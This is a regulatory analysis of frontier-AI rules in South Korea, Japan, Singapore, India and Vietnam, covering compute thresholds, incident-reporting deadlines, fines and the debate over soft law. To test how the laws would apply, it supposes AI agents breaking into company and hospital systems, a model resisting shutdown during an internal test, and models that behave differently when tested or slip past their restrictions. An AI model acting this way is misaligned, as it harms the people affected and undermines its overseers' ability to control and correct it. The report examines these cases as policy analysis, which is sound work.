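Many of the largest models use only some of their parameters to process each token. For these models, the rule of thumb from the first section, six operations per parameter per training token, should count only the active parameters.

Suppose that a developer in California trains a model with 400 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

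That is nearly five times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk, but less than half of South Korea's threshold. The developer then trains a successor with 1 trillion active parameters on 30 trillion tokens:

6 × 10^12 × (3 × 10^13) = 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP.

The successor meets the Korean compute condition. Its developer would owe safety duties only if the model also met the conditions on technology and severity, which can't be determined by calculation.

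The formula covers the main training run and leaves out much of what developers do afterwards. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many answers and then learns from the ones that score well. Generating a token takes roughly two operations per active parameter, and training on it takes another six. For the smaller model, that comes to about 3.2 × 10^12 FLOP per token. The model would need another 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP to reach the Korean threshold, so it would have to generate and train on about 16 trillion tokens of its own answers. If regulators counted only the training, it would take about 22 trillion.

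So the same model could be above or below the threshold depending on what counts as training. The rule-of-thumb formula also omits the compute used for abandoned training runs, for the extra processing that long texts require, and for generating training data with a larger model. The ministry's guidelines include methods for measuring compute, according to Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*. A developer close to the threshold would have to use those methods instead of the formula.

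### How the Korean test differs from the EU's

The tenfold difference between the compute thresholds matters less than their legal effect. Exceeding the EU's threshold only creates a presumption, whereas in South Korea a model must exceed the threshold and also meet other conditions to be covered.

| | EU systemic-risk tier | South Korean high-performance AI |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | More than 10^25 FLOP | At least 10^26 FLOP |
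| Effect of passing the threshold | Presumption that the model belongs in the tier | One of three conditions met |
| A dangerous model below the threshold | The Commission can designate it | Article 32 does not apply |
| What the rule covers | General-purpose models | AI systems of any kind |

The EU would presume that a model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP belongs in its systemic-risk tier. South Korea could not apply Article 32 to that model until the government amended the Decree, even if the model gave expert help with a pathogen. But Park points out that the Korean rule is wider in covering AI systems in general, so a specialised system for designing proteins could qualify if it were trained with enough compute.

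South Korea's own models are far below the threshold. Park finds that none reaches 10^26 FLOP, which is consistent with the survey by Schwab and colleagues. The research group Epoch AI estimates that two American models, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5, were trained with 5 × 10^26 and 3.8 × 10^26 FLOP respectively. Park calls such figures speculative because the developers have not confirmed them.

A model may already qualify even though there has been no public ruling. Article 32 requires developers to report to the minister but does not require the developer or the minister to disclose the report, so a company could have submitted its documents without the public knowing.

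### What the developer must do

A developer whose system meets the three conditions must identify, assess and mitigate risks throughout the system's life cycle. It must also set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results of both to the minister. Article 32 itself imposes only these duties. The practical detail is in the AI safety guideline, which South Korea's safety institute drafted. Eichen gives the fullest English-language account of the guideline.

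To identify risks, the developer draws on research, past incidents and red-teaming. It looks for systemic risks, errors, bias, security weaknesses and ways to misuse the system, and it updates its documents every quarter. A group that must be independent of the development, business and marketing teams then rates each risk by severity, likelihood and how well the company can manage it. Serious risks need approval at a higher level, and the developer repeats the assessment after each fix to see whether it worked.

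The developer also decides in advance what counts as a safety incident. The guidance's examples are harmful or illegal output, leaks of personal data, major malfunctions, loss of control, and physical or social harm. A dedicated team monitors for incidents and has to report them quickly.

| Event | Deadline for telling the ministry |
|---|---|
| The system is found to meet the three conditions | Three months, for documents on risk management and incident response |
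| A modification increases the risk, or the developer discovers a new risk | One month |
| The developer learns of a safety incident | 24 hours for the first report |
| First response to the incident | Seven days |
| Resolution of the incident | 15 days |

Suppose an agent built on the Californian developer's larger model broke into a customer's computer system in Seoul. If the model qualified, the developer would have to tell the ministry within a day. Korean officials would then have information about a frontier model that few other Asian governments could demand by law.

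It is less clear that a similar break-in during an internal test would count. The Act defines a developer as someone who develops and provides AI, which suggests that duties begin once a company offers AI to others. But Article 32 covers the entire AI life cycle, and a company with one AI product on the Korean market is already a developer. The ministry could read the Act as either covering or excluding an unreleased model.

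Another company that substantially modifies a qualifying system may also take on the developer's duties, for example by changing at least a third of the system's parameters or fine-tuning it in a way that alters its risks. According to Eichen, connecting the system to high-impact AI can have the same effect. These duties are a heavy burden for a firm that never saw the original training data and may be unable to test for dangers the first developer created.

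How binding the deadlines are depends partly on a notice whose status is uncertain. Article 32(3) requires the minister to publish the methods of compliance and reporting, and the ministry released a draft Safety Assurance Notice together with the draft Decree. According to Baker Botts, the draft defines which systems the duties cover, including the compute threshold and risk criteria. Its reporting schedule differed from the one in the table and included yearly updates and a report within seven days of a serious incident.

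The final Decree, rather than the draft notice, now defines which systems qualify. Park still describes the remaining details as matters for the notice and guidelines, while Shin & Kim and Eichen mention no final notice. Eichen also does not say which deadlines come from binding rules and which from the guideline. If the 24-hour deadline appears only in the guideline, a late report would not by itself break the law, but the developer would still legally have to respond to incidents and submit results.

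### Reaching developers abroad

The Act applies to foreign companies whose AI affects users or markets in South Korea, as the law firm Cooley explains. A company with no address or office there must appoint a domestic representative if it meets any one of these thresholds in Article 29 of the Decree:

- total revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about $660 million) in the previous year
- revenue from AI services of at least 10 billion won (about $6.6 million) in the previous year
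- an average of at least 1 million daily users in South Korea during the last three months of that year.

A company must also appoint a representative if it has been fined for disobeying an order from the ministry. The representative submits the safety documents for high-performance AI, asks the ministry to confirm whether a system is high-impact, and helps the company comply with the high-impact rules.

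According to *South Korea May Regret Being First with New AI Law* (Mok, 2026), only a few foreign firms, including Google and OpenAI, are likely to need a local representative. None of the thresholds for this requirement refers to compute or capability. They work well for an established company with many Korean customers, but a well-funded new laboratory could train a model far above 10^26 FLOP while having little revenue and few Korean users. It would still owe the safety duties if it provided a qualifying model in South Korea, but the ministry would have no local representative to contact.

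### Fines and the grace period

Before the ministry can fine a company for breaching the safety duties, it must establish the breach and order the company to correct or stop it. If the company disobeys, the ministry can fine it up to 30 million won, or about $20,000. The other grounds for a fine are failing to give users advance notice about AI and failing to appoint a required representative. The EU's maximum fine for model providers is more than 800 times as high.

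The Korean fine would be negligible for a frontier developer. As in China, an order to suspend a service could cost it far more, but the ministry would find the order harder to enforce against a company with no Korean office. A company that sells to banks and government agencies may care more about its reputation than about either penalty.

The ministry announced a grace period of at least one year from 22 January 2026, during which it generally refrains from investigations and fines. It makes exceptions for serious social harm, such as deaths or human rights violations, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US Commerce Department guide. Shin & Kim write that the pause also covers corrective orders, while Eichen stresses that the ministry keeps the power to issue them.

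The duties have applied since January, and 이근우 warns companies that only the sanctions are deferred. The grace period can end no earlier than 22 January 2027, and the ministry could still extend it. *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (Lee, 2026), a Stimson Center paper, recommends phasing in enforcement with higher penalties instead of another extension.

### Is the Act too blunt or too weak?

One of the most detailed pro-industry objections is *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy*, published in September 2025 by ITIF, a technology policy think tank in Washington. It calls compute "not a reliable predictor of risk" and asks parliament to remove it from Article 32. It proposes that the safety institute test AI systems after deployment, monitor failures and publish its findings, so that oversight depends on how systems perform.

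The final Decree addresses part of this criticism, since a large but harmless model no longer qualifies on compute alone. It still doesn't cover a smaller model that turns out to be dangerous. ITIF's alternative would cover that model, but only after release, when thieves might already have copied its weights or attackers might have used it. A better system would use compute to decide which developers must test before release, and let the safety institute examine any model that later causes concern.

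Korean start-ups complain about cost and confusion. Mok reports that 98 percent of the 101 AI start-ups surveyed by the industry group Startup Alliance had no system in place to comply with the Act. This is good evidence that small firms were unprepared for the rules on labelling and high-impact AI. It is little evidence about the rules for high-performance AI, because no Korean start-up trains models on that scale. Foreign firms have also complained that the law creates uncertainty, while local firms fear that it will burden them more than it burdens their foreign competitors. President Lee Jae-myung urged lawmakers to listen to the industry's concerns.

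Civil society groups argue that the Act protects too few people. Park, who favours lighter and more specific regulation, argues that it protects the wrong people. Suppose one company develops a hiring program, another resells it, and a third uses it to reject a job applicant. Under the ministry's interpretation, the developer and the reseller have duties towards the hiring company, which counts as a "user". The hiring company is not regulated, and the applicant's only direct benefit is from an impact assessment, which the Act encourages but does not require.

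At a seminar in Seoul on 16 November 2026, the lawyer Kang Ji-won described a similar gap in banking (김, 2026, *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*). A bank that screens loan applications with its own AI could argue that it provides customers with loans, not AI, and therefore owes them no notice. Kang asked the government to rule out that reading, but did not claim that the bank would be exempt. Kang also found it unclear whether setting insurance premiums or trading shares automatically would count as high-impact.

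At the same event, Jeong Jun-hwa of the National Assembly Research Service raised a problem closer to frontier models. An AI agent can take many steps in a short time, so investigators may struggle to find which step caused an accident. Jeong wants companies to keep records that let them reconstruct events, and wants the law to divide responsibility more clearly between the developer and the company that runs the agent. Jeong also thinks the Act has too few provisions on compensating victims, but warned against adding rules before anyone has assessed their social and economic effects.

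The ministry has responded mainly by promising clearer guidance. In September 2026 it was revising its guideline to make the criteria for high-impact AI more concrete (Seoul Shinmun, 2026, *생명·안전 침해 땐 'AI 책임' 부과*). The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, rejected calls to slow AI development, arguing that a country trying to catch up cannot slow down as a leader can, but still needs working brakes for the risks (박, 2026, *배경훈 부총리 “AI 속도조절 'No'…빠르고 더 안전하게 프론티어까지”*). On the day of the November seminar, the government said it would supplement the Act to support business innovation.

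Clearer guidance could resolve much of the confusion over labels, loans and hiring, but it cannot extend Article 32 to a dangerous model below 10^26 FLOP or raise the fine, because the Decree and the Act set those limits. One of nine amendment bills introduced between late June and early August 2026 would give the state power to designate and manage high-risk models that threaten national security or public safety, according to *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026). Its sponsors, led by the opposition lawmaker Kim Sung-won, argue that the current law lacks adequate safety management for such models. Depending on how parliament defined "high-risk", the power could work much like the European Commission's and cover dangerous models below the compute threshold.

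## How do Japan, Singapore and India govern advanced models without binding duties on developers?

Japan, Singapore and India do not legally require the developer of a frontier model to test it for dangerous capabilities, assess its risks or report its failures as AI incidents. They publish guidance and rely on other pressures to make companies follow it. Japan relies on companies' relationships with ministries and on the government's power as a buyer. Singapore relies on customers' expectations, backed by sectoral laws that apply whether or not a company uses AI. India's enforceable rules are mainly about online platforms and cyber incidents.

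Japan, Singapore and India don't use a compute threshold to decide which models their documents cover. Schwab and colleagues found that the documents instead describe the technology or the kind of content it produces, so a model trained with 10^26 FLOP usually falls under the same guidance as a much smaller one.

| Country | Instrument | Who has to follow it | Consequence of ignoring it |
|---|---|---|---|
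| Japan | AI Promotion Act, 2025 | The state; companies "must cooperate" | No penalty |
| Japan | Procurement guideline, 2026 | Officials, and suppliers through their contracts | Loss of government business |
| Singapore | Frameworks for generative AI (2024) and agents (2026) | Nobody | None in law |
| Singapore | Personal Data Protection Act | Organisations that handle personal data | Fines |
| India | AI Governance Guidelines, 2025 | Nobody | None in law |
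| India | Intermediary rules, 2026 | Online intermediaries, such as social media platforms | Loss of legal immunity for users' content |
| India | Cyber-incident directions, 2022 | Companies, data centres and public bodies | Fine or imprisonment |

### Japan's duty to cooperate

Japan's AI Promotion Act aims to make Japan "the friendliest country to develop and utilize AI", according to the official summary, Japanese Law Translation's *Outline of the Act on Promotion*. Only Article 7 is in substance addressed to companies. Under it, anyone who develops, provides or uses AI in business "must cooperate with the measures implemented by the national government" (Japanese Law Translation, *Act on Promotion of Research and Development*, 2025). This wording is firmer than the rest of the article, which only tells companies to "endeavor" to become more efficient and create new industries, but the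 Act does not define what cooperation involves. The law firm Hogan Lovells reads the responsibilities in Article 7 as non-binding in its *APAC AI Monitor* (2025).

Suppose people in Osaka use a Californian developer's model to break into company networks. Under Article 16, the government can collect information, analyse how the misuse harmed citizens' rights, and give the developer guidance or advice. Under Article 25, the AI Strategic Headquarters, made up of the prime minister and the whole cabinet, can ask a private company for help if it finds this "particularly necessary". If the developer refuses to hand over its test results, the government cannot use the Act to force it to, because the Act gives regulators no power to compel access to systems or data, according to PPC Land. The government could still publish what it had learned and use other laws against the hackers.

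Article 13 requires the government to write guidelines in line with international norms. The Headquarters adopted these guidelines on 19 December 2025, and four days later the cabinet approved the AI Basic Plan, which sets the government's priorities. Two ministries also maintain more detailed AI Guidelines for Business. The latest version, from March 2026, has ten common principles, including safety, transparency and fair competition, and defines AI agents. Developers can learn from these documents what officials expect, but they do not need approval to release a model, and the Act has no risk tiers that would place frontier models under stricter rules.

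### How Japan tests what it buys

Japan has more control over developers when the government is their customer. *The Guideline for Japanese Government’s Procurements and Utilizations of Generative AI* (Digital Agency, 2026) is mandatory for officials and took full effect on 1 September 2026. It applies to suppliers only through the tender documents and contracts that officials write. A developer that doesn't want to accept the terms can give up government business and still serve other customers in Japan.

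When a Japanese ministry wants to use an AI system, such as a chatbot that answers parents' questions about childcare benefits, its Chief AI Officer first judges the risk. The officer considers how serious a mistake could be, who will use the system, and whether an official will check its answers. The Digital Agency counts a tool that writes and sends email replies without a human check as high-risk, even if only one ministry uses it. A search assistant that directs registered users to the right official page can be low-risk. The officer reports probable high-risk projects to an advisory board, on which Japan's safety institute is represented, but makes the final decision.

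Before launch, officials run test scenarios, which can include red-teaming, to see whether the chatbot works reliably or gives biased or inappropriate answers. If the developer releases a major update or trains the model much further, officials check quality, bias and security again before users get the new version, taking the purpose and cost into account. This is sensible because a developer can change the model behind a service without changing anything the user sees. Officials must also obtain information about the model's architecture and performance, and try to obtain information about its training data where that is reasonable.

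Much of the detail in Japan's procurement guideline is in a checklist for suppliers. Hamamoto (2026), in *Reading DS-920, Japan's Government Guideline for Procuring Generative AI*, counts 33 requirements, 20 of them basic ones that officials should normally impose. A supplier must be able to identify the model and its version, and must design the system so that the ministry can change suppliers later. Being able to switch gives the government more influence over the supplier.

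The government is also looking for alternatives to American models. eWeek's *Japan Tests Domestic LLMs Against Claude and Amazon Nova in Government AI Pilot* describes a plan to compare three Japanese models with the foreign ones in blind tests between September and November 2026. The Digital Agency intends to use the findings when considering procurement for fiscal 2027 and later. Sekiguchi (2026) reports in *Japan government AI trial puts vendor know-how safeguards in focus* that the trial makes a model's development history and the legality of its training data part of the procurement process.

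However, the guideline has three weaknesses as a form of frontier oversight. Its tests are mostly about the quality of a public service. Its examples of incidents include discriminatory output, false information that harms a user, and a synthetic voice resembling a celebrity's, but not an agent breaking into other systems. It also excludes systems that handle state secrets or sensitive security information, where a failure could do the most damage, although other rules may cover them.

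The third weakness is that the developer may not be a party to the contract. A ministry can buy a model through a cloud company, and the government's security register then covers the cloud platform without listing each model on it. Officials would have to ask the cloud company how the model was trained and tested, and the company may not know.

The Digital Agency includes agents in its oversight structure and incident reporting but still sets few detailed requirements for them. If a ministry's employees can build agents that act without anyone checking the output, the ministry must either restrict such agents or have employees report them before use.

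Officials also need advice from the National Cyber Office before they use services such as the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek, even if the services are free. The stated concern is that a foreign government could censor or seize data on servers in its territory. Hamamoto notes that the original warning, from February 2025, covered this legal risk but did not assess the model itself.

### Does guidance in Japan mean "obey"?

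A Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". The expert cited the screening of telecommunications suppliers on national security grounds, where the government's guidance did not name its target but companies understood whom it meant. If AI developers respond the same way, the lack of fines in the AI Promotion Act matters much less than it seems.

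The remark comes from a single anonymous interview, and Schwab and colleagues did not study whether companies comply in practice. It is good evidence that an informed person in Japan considers this kind of pressure real, but not of how often the pressure works or whether it works on AI developers at all. The telecommunications example may not apply to AI, because the ministry that oversees carriers also allocates the radio spectrum they depend on, while a developer in San Francisco needs no comparable permission from the Japanese government. Guidance is therefore likely to have more effect on a Japanese company that builds products with a foreign model than on the company that trained it.

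Japanese law also limits how much officials can pressure companies. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, guidance depends on voluntary cooperation, and officials may not treat a company unfavourably for refusing it. Companies may still follow the guidance because they expect to need the ministry's goodwill later. But a foreign developer with good lawyers and few other dealings with the ministry could rely on the Act to refuse.

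### Singapore's frameworks and the laws beside them

Singapore has published some of the most practical guidance in the region. Its digital regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority, issued the Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI in May 2024 with the AI Verify Foundation, which develops testing tools. The framework covers nine areas, including data, testing, incident reporting, security and content labelling. It encourages developers to let outsiders test their models and to disclose how they trained and tested them in a standard format, much like the ingredient list on food.

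Some of these proposals could later become firm requirements. Schwab and colleagues report that the framework includes plans for a baseline set of required safety tests and, eventually, an accreditation scheme. As of July 2026, a developer could still ignore the framework without breaking the law. Incident reporting is also unfinished, because the authorities must first decide which incidents are serious enough to report. Under its 2023 national AI strategy, the government has committed to testing frontier models itself, but it has no legal right to demand access to them.

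*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S et al., 2026) notes that Singapore added a framework for AI agents in January 2026. Singapore's framework recommends that organisations limit an agent's powers in advance, make specific people accountable for it, add technical controls and teach users what it can do. For example, a hospital that uses an agent to book appointments could give it access only to the scheduling system and require staff to approve important steps, such as cancelling an operation. It could also start with one department and watch the results.

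The organization that deploys the agent is responsible for most of that work, and much of it is useful whichever model the agent runs on. But a hospital could not use these controls to find out whether the model behaves differently when it recognises a test, or whether it could find a way around the restrictions.

Companies have commercial reasons to follow the frameworks. A bank or hospital in Singapore may ask its suppliers for the recommended tests, especially if its own regulator expects careful risk management. Binding laws apply alongside:

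- Under the Personal Data Protection Act, an organization must report a serious data breach within three days of assessing it. The maximum fine is S$1 million or, for larger organizations, 10 percent of annual turnover in Singapore if that is higher.
- An election law passed in 2024 bans realistic AI-generated content that shows candidates saying or doing things they never did. The ban applies during the election period.
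- Software that diagnoses patients or guides their treatment may need registration as a medical device.

A chatbot company could therefore face a large fine in Singapore for leaking patients' records, but none under these laws for releasing a model that gave expert help with a pathogen. The privacy regulator's 2026 guidelines on personal data in generative AI explain existing duties and add none for model developers.

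### India's guidelines, platform rules and six-hour notice

India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology published the AI Governance Guidelines in November 2025. The ministry based them on seven principles, including "innovation over restraint", and on the view that existing laws can deal with most AI risks for now. It did not propose a general AI law.

India's guidelines address loss of control more specifically than South Korea's binding law does. Under the guidelines, an AI system should get human approval before it takes critical actions autonomously, and testers should check whether people can control it. Schwab and colleagues found tests of controllability in only two of the jurisdictions they studied, India and the Australian state of New South Wales. A committee on AI in finance has also recommended red-teaming and independent audits. The guidelines and the committee's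 recommendations are advisory, so neither requires developers to run these tests.

India's intermediary rules, amended in February 2026, are binding. An intermediary is a company that carries or hosts other people's content, such as a social media platform, and Indian law normally protects it from liability for what its users post. To keep this protection, known as safe harbour, a platform must label realistic AI-generated images, audio and video, and remove unlawful content within three hours of an official order, down from 36 hours. Intermediaries must also report an offence when another law requires it, but Schwab and colleagues note that the rules set no deadline for doing so.

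These rules can affect the developer of a frontier model if it also runs a service that creates images or video. Such a service must take technical measures against several kinds of unlawful material, including content about making explosives or weapons. This duty resembles a frontier safety duty but is narrower, because the definition of synthetic content covers only sound and pictures. A chatbot's written instructions for making a weapon would fall outside it, although other criminal laws might apply.

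India's shortest reporting deadline comes from cybersecurity law. Since 2022, companies, data centres and public bodies have had to notify CERT-In, the national cyber emergency team, within six hours of noticing a listed incident. The list includes attacks on AI systems, and those who fail to comply can face a fine or up to a year in prison. Two later CERT-In guidelines apply the same six-hour deadline to AI. Schwab and colleagues found that India names AI-assisted exploitation among the events that trigger the deadline.

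India has five provisions on reporting serious AI incidents, as many as the EU, but none is addressed to model developers. If an AI agent broke into a hospital's computers in Chennai, the hospital would have to tell CERT-In within six hours, compared with 24 hours in the South Korean guidance. But the deadline applies because of the attack on a computer system, and the report might contain little about the model. If the developer had seen the same model resist shutdown in an internal test, without a security breach, it would probably not have to tell CERT-In.

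For AI incidents more broadly, by contrast, the 2025 guidelines propose a national database and encourage organizations to report without fear of penalties, so that the government can learn where harm occurs. A good argument for this is that a company that expects a fine may define an incident narrowly or avoid looking for one. In American aviation, pilots who confidentially report their own unintentional mistakes can avoid some penalties, and investigators have learned a great deal from the reports.

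But airlines in the United States must also report accidents. India's plan has no equivalent duty for serious AI incidents, so the developers with the most to hide can choose not to report. The two Indian systems may also conflict. A company that sends a candid report to the voluntary database could reveal that it missed CERT-In's six-hour deadline, unless the government keeps the reports separate or protects the people who file them.

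### The case for and against soft law

Governments can change soft law quickly. Japan revised its procurement guideline about a year after the first edition to cover more kinds of generative AI and add rules on agents that employees build. South Korea, by contrast, would have to amend a decree to lower its compute threshold. A government may reasonably prefer a document it can rewrite quickly when nobody knows which safety tests will still be useful in two years.

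Voluntary guidance can also cover more serious risks, because companies have less reason to contest its wording. Schwab and colleagues looked for provisions that require or recommend assessing, before release, whether a model helps people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They found five in EU instruments and one elsewhere, in Singapore's voluntary testing framework. South Korea's AI Basic Act names no catastrophic risk of this kind, so a careful developer could learn more about dangerous capabilities from Singapore's guidance.

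Advocates of soft law also argue that it encourages developers to cooperate with safety institutes, which need them to share models, technical details and staff time. Developers may respond through lawyers or withhold their products if a small country threatens penalties, but may grant it early access if it offers useful testing. Binding law can also be weak, as South Korea's small fines show.

The weakness of voluntary cooperation is that developers can end it whenever they want. A Canadian expert told Schwab and colleagues that Canada's voluntary code has little influence because major frontier developers have not signed it. Even evaluators who get access to models complain that the access is inconsistent and that they have days instead of weeks to do the work. The safety institutes in Japan, Singapore and India also cannot make a developer fix or withdraw a dangerous model.

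Governments also learn less. Schwab and colleagues list Japan and Singapore among the jurisdictions whose risk-assessment provisions do not require anyone to send the results to an authority. A developer can follow their guidance fully, discover a serious problem and not report it, and the government may not know that it has anything to ask about.

A dispute in January 2026 allows a rough comparison of the two kinds of pressure. People on the social network X were using Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to create sexualised images of real people. India's technology ministry gave X 72 hours to act and warned that it could lose safe harbour. Indian officials found X's first response inadequate, and said it then blocked about 3,500 items and deleted more than 600 accounts. Japan's Cabinet Office asked X to improve its safeguards, and the responsible minister said the government would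 consider all options if the company did not.

X restricted Grok's image editing that month. Several other governments were also threatening action, so neither Japan nor India can take sole credit. Still, India could point to a specific legal loss X faced and got a specific response, while Japan could mainly point to what it might do later. But X could comply by deleting posts and blocking requests, without changing the model.

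Informal demands have also proved fragile in India. In March 2024 the same ministry issued an advisory telling platforms to get explicit government permission before offering undertested AI models to Indian users. Start-ups and investors objected, and the ministry dropped the permission requirement two weeks later. Supporters of soft law can fairly say that a bad rule disappeared quickly, but developers may have learned to protest before complying.

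Soft law works well for developers that already want to be careful and need guidance on how. It suits AI agents and testing methods, where practice changes every few months. It works poorly in the few situations where a government must get information or stop an activity, such as when there is a serious incident or a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. A short binding duty to report and answer questions would fill most of that gap, and guidance could still cover the technical details.

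### Are binding rules on the way?

As of 15 August 2026, Prabhakar and colleagues still described Japan as relying on guidance, information requests and public disclosure, and Singapore's governance tools as nonbinding. Schwab and colleagues, whose survey closed two weeks earlier, found that only the EU and South Korea had binding, economy-wide duties on developers to assess risk. Japan's rules became stricter on 1 September, but only for officials and the companies that sell to them.

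Japan's ruling Liberal Democratic Party titled a section of its *AI White Paper 2.0* (2026) "From 'More or Less Regulation' to 'Designing Trust'", a slogan that could accompany either stricter or looser rules. The AI Promotion Act requires the government to review how the Act is working in light of international trends and to take further measures if it finds them necessary. A duty to answer information requests under Article 16 would be a modest amendment, and it would give officials a legal obligation to cite if a foreign developer declined to cooperate.

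Singapore could make its proposed baseline of safety tests mandatory, perhaps first for models used in banks and hospitals, which regulators already oversee. India has already used its intermediary rules to add AI duties under an existing statute, without passing a general AI law. It could similarly extend the six-hour notice to serious failures of an AI model, if the cybersecurity provisions of its technology law cover incidents that did not involve a cyberattack.

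## What do Vietnam, Taiwan and the rest of Southeast Asia add?

Vietnam has Southeast Asia's first general AI law, and unlike the guidance in Japan, Singapore and India, it binds the companies that build and use AI. Its duties depend almost entirely on what people use a system for, so a frontier model has no special status. Taiwan's AI Basic Act binds the government instead of companies, and much of its effect depends on rules that individual authorities still have to write. In the rest of Southeast Asia, developers mostly face voluntary guides and unfinished bills.

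### Vietnam's risk tiers

Vietnam's National Assembly left many details of the law to the government, which supplied most of them during 2026. Decree 142, in force since 1 May, sets out how companies classify systems and report incidents. The Prime Minister issued the list of high-risk systems on 30 June, and it took effect on 15 August, according to LuatVietnam's *Decision 33/2026/QD-TTg List of High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The government also planned a second decree for 2026, but it concerns a national fund for AI development, according to *Vietnam to establish national AI development fund* by the state broadcaster VOV.

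| Tier | Test in Article 9 of the law | What the provider must do before launch |
|---|---|---|
| High | The system can significantly harm life, health, rights, public interests or national security | Prepare a dossier, notify the ministry and complete a conformity assessment |
| Medium | The system can confuse or manipulate users who do not realise that they are dealing with AI | Prepare a dossier and notify the ministry |
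| Low | All other systems | Classify the system; publishing basic information is voluntary |

The decree narrows the test for the high tier, which read alone could cover a chatbot that helps somebody build a weapon. Nam Dương's *How are artificial intelligence systems classified?* reproduces Article 6, under which high-risk systems are those on the Prime Minister's list. *Update Decree 142/2026/ND-CP guiding the Artificial Intelligence Law in Vietnam*, a summary by the law firm Viet Law, suggests that general criteria, such as the severity of possible harm and the number of people affected, could also put an unlisted system in the high tier. Article 6 leaves little room for that, so the criteria more likely guide the Prime Minister in deciding what to list.

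Vietnam's list of high-risk AI systems has 46 entries: 31 in transport, seven in ethnic and religious affairs, three in education, two each in health care and banking, and one in court proceedings. Rahmat Lim & Partners explain in *Vietnam identifies high-risk AI systems across six sectors* (2026) that a system must match an entry's exact description, and that being used in a listed sector is not enough. Software that grants loans, for example, counts as high-risk only if no credit officer independently approves the decision and the loan reaches a threshold set by the central bank.

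Many of the aviation entries likewise apply only when no pilot, controller or engineer confirms what the system does, so a company can often avoid the high tier by adding a human approval step. This step makes the service safer if the person approving has the time and knowledge to disagree with the system. None of the entries covers help with weapons or autonomous hacking.

### Who classifies and who checks

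In Vietnam, the provider classifies its own system by risk before launch and is legally responsible for the accuracy of the classification. If it can't determine the risk tier, it can ask the Ministry of Science and Technology for guidance. For a medium- or high-risk system, it notifies the ministry through a national portal, which automatically issues an identification code. Unlike a Chinese provider, it does not have to wait for officials to accept the filing. Inspectors can later order a new classification or suspend the system if they find errors or dishonest statements.

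Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Takes Major Step in AI Governance with New Guiding Decree* (2026) reports that the portal for this procedure had not opened as of 5 June and that the government had announced no formal alternative. Yet according to Viet An Law, companies with systems already in operation were supposed to submit a notice and a transition plan through the portal before 30 June.

High-risk systems also need a conformity assessment, a check that they meet the law's requirements on risk management, data quality, technical records and human oversight. The provider must repeat it after significant changes. It can do the assessment itself or hire a recognised body, unless the list demands outside certification. Only six of the 46 entries do:

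- four systems that make or carry out decisions about ethnic policy, welfare support or religious classification without adequate human review
- robots that treat patients without a health professional confirming each adjustment
- large-scale biometric identification for public-interest civil cases.

Providers can assess all 31 transport systems themselves, including software that keeps aircraft apart without a controller's approval. Separate aviation rules may explain this, since the list exempts some conventional flight equipment that already has a type certificate. Even so, the choice of entries reflects concern about unfair administrative decisions at least as much as physical danger.

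Outside certification also requires qualified certifiers. *Vietnam’s New AI Decree 142* (VCI Legal, 2026) reported that it was still unclear in May 2026 which organisations were licensed to certify.

Providers do not have to reveal source code or model parameters in routine reporting. Inspectors have wider access when investigating a violation or incident, and can demand system logs and training data. A provider that rents a foreign model over the internet may have no training data to hand over, and Decree 142 limits the dossier to information the provider can lawfully obtain and control.

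### Foreign companies, damages and deadlines

Vietnam's AI law applies to foreign organisations that take part in AI activities in the country. Dang and Thai's *Need-to-know aspects ahead of AI law* interprets this as covering a system that a company develops entirely abroad and then provides there. Every foreign provider of a high-risk system needs a legal contact point in Vietnam. If the system requires outside certification, the provider needs a commercial presence or an authorised representative there.

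Because so few entries require certification, most foreign AI companies can serve Vietnam without opening an office. A developer that offers only a general chatbot does not even need the contact point. The government considered a stricter rule in February 2026 but left it out of the final decree, as Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines concerning local operations requirement in decree implementing Law on Artificial Intelligence* records. According to Tilleke & Gibbins, the decree does not settle how the representative rule applies to cross-border services.

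Vietnam's rule on damages is more favourable to victims. If a high-risk system causes harm even though everyone has followed the rules, the deployer must compensate the victim. The deployer can then ask the provider or developer for reimbursement, subject to any agreement between them. The victim does not have to work out which company in the supply chain made a mistake, whereas a patient harmed by a chatbot in China would have to prove fault.

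The deployer could still bear the whole cost. A large foreign developer may insist on a contract that excludes reimbursement, and a deployer such as a provincial hospital has little power to negotiate. The law encourages deployers and providers to take out liability insurance but does not require it. The deployer owes nothing if the victim intentionally caused all the damage, and usually nothing if the damage resulted from force majeure or an emergency. If a hacker causes the harm, the hacker must pay, and a deployer or provider whose fault let the hacker in is jointly liable.

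Companies that violate the Act can face administrative or criminal penalties, but it sets no fine. Under the government's November 2025 draft, a company that repeatedly broke the rules on banned AI systems could have had to pay as much as 2 percent of its worldwide revenue (Dinh, 2025, *Vietnam's new draft AI law eases compliance burdens for foreign firms*).

Systems that were already running on 1 March 2026 have 12 months to comply, or 18 months in health care, education and finance. The list of high-risk systems came with its own timetable.

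| System | Deadline for compliance |
|---|---|
| Running before 1 March 2026, in health care, education or finance | 1 September 2027 |
| Running before 1 March 2026, in any other field | 1 March 2027 |
| On the high-risk list and running before 15 August 2026 | The same two dates, depending on the field |
| On the high-risk list and launched in the six months after 15 August 2026 | 1 March 2027 |

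Existing systems can keep running during the grace period unless the authorities find a risk of serious harm. According to VCI Legal, the labeling requirement for deepfakes has no grace period.

### Does any provision reach a general-purpose model?

Vietnam's legislators considered duties for developers of general-purpose AI models but dropped the idea. According to Baker McKenzie's *Vietnam*, an earlier draft would have required these developers to keep documentation and respect intellectual property, and also to carry out evaluations and maintain cybersecurity if their models posed systemic risk. The drafters took these requirements from the EU. Dinh reported that they had cut the duties by November 2025, and the enacted law contains none.

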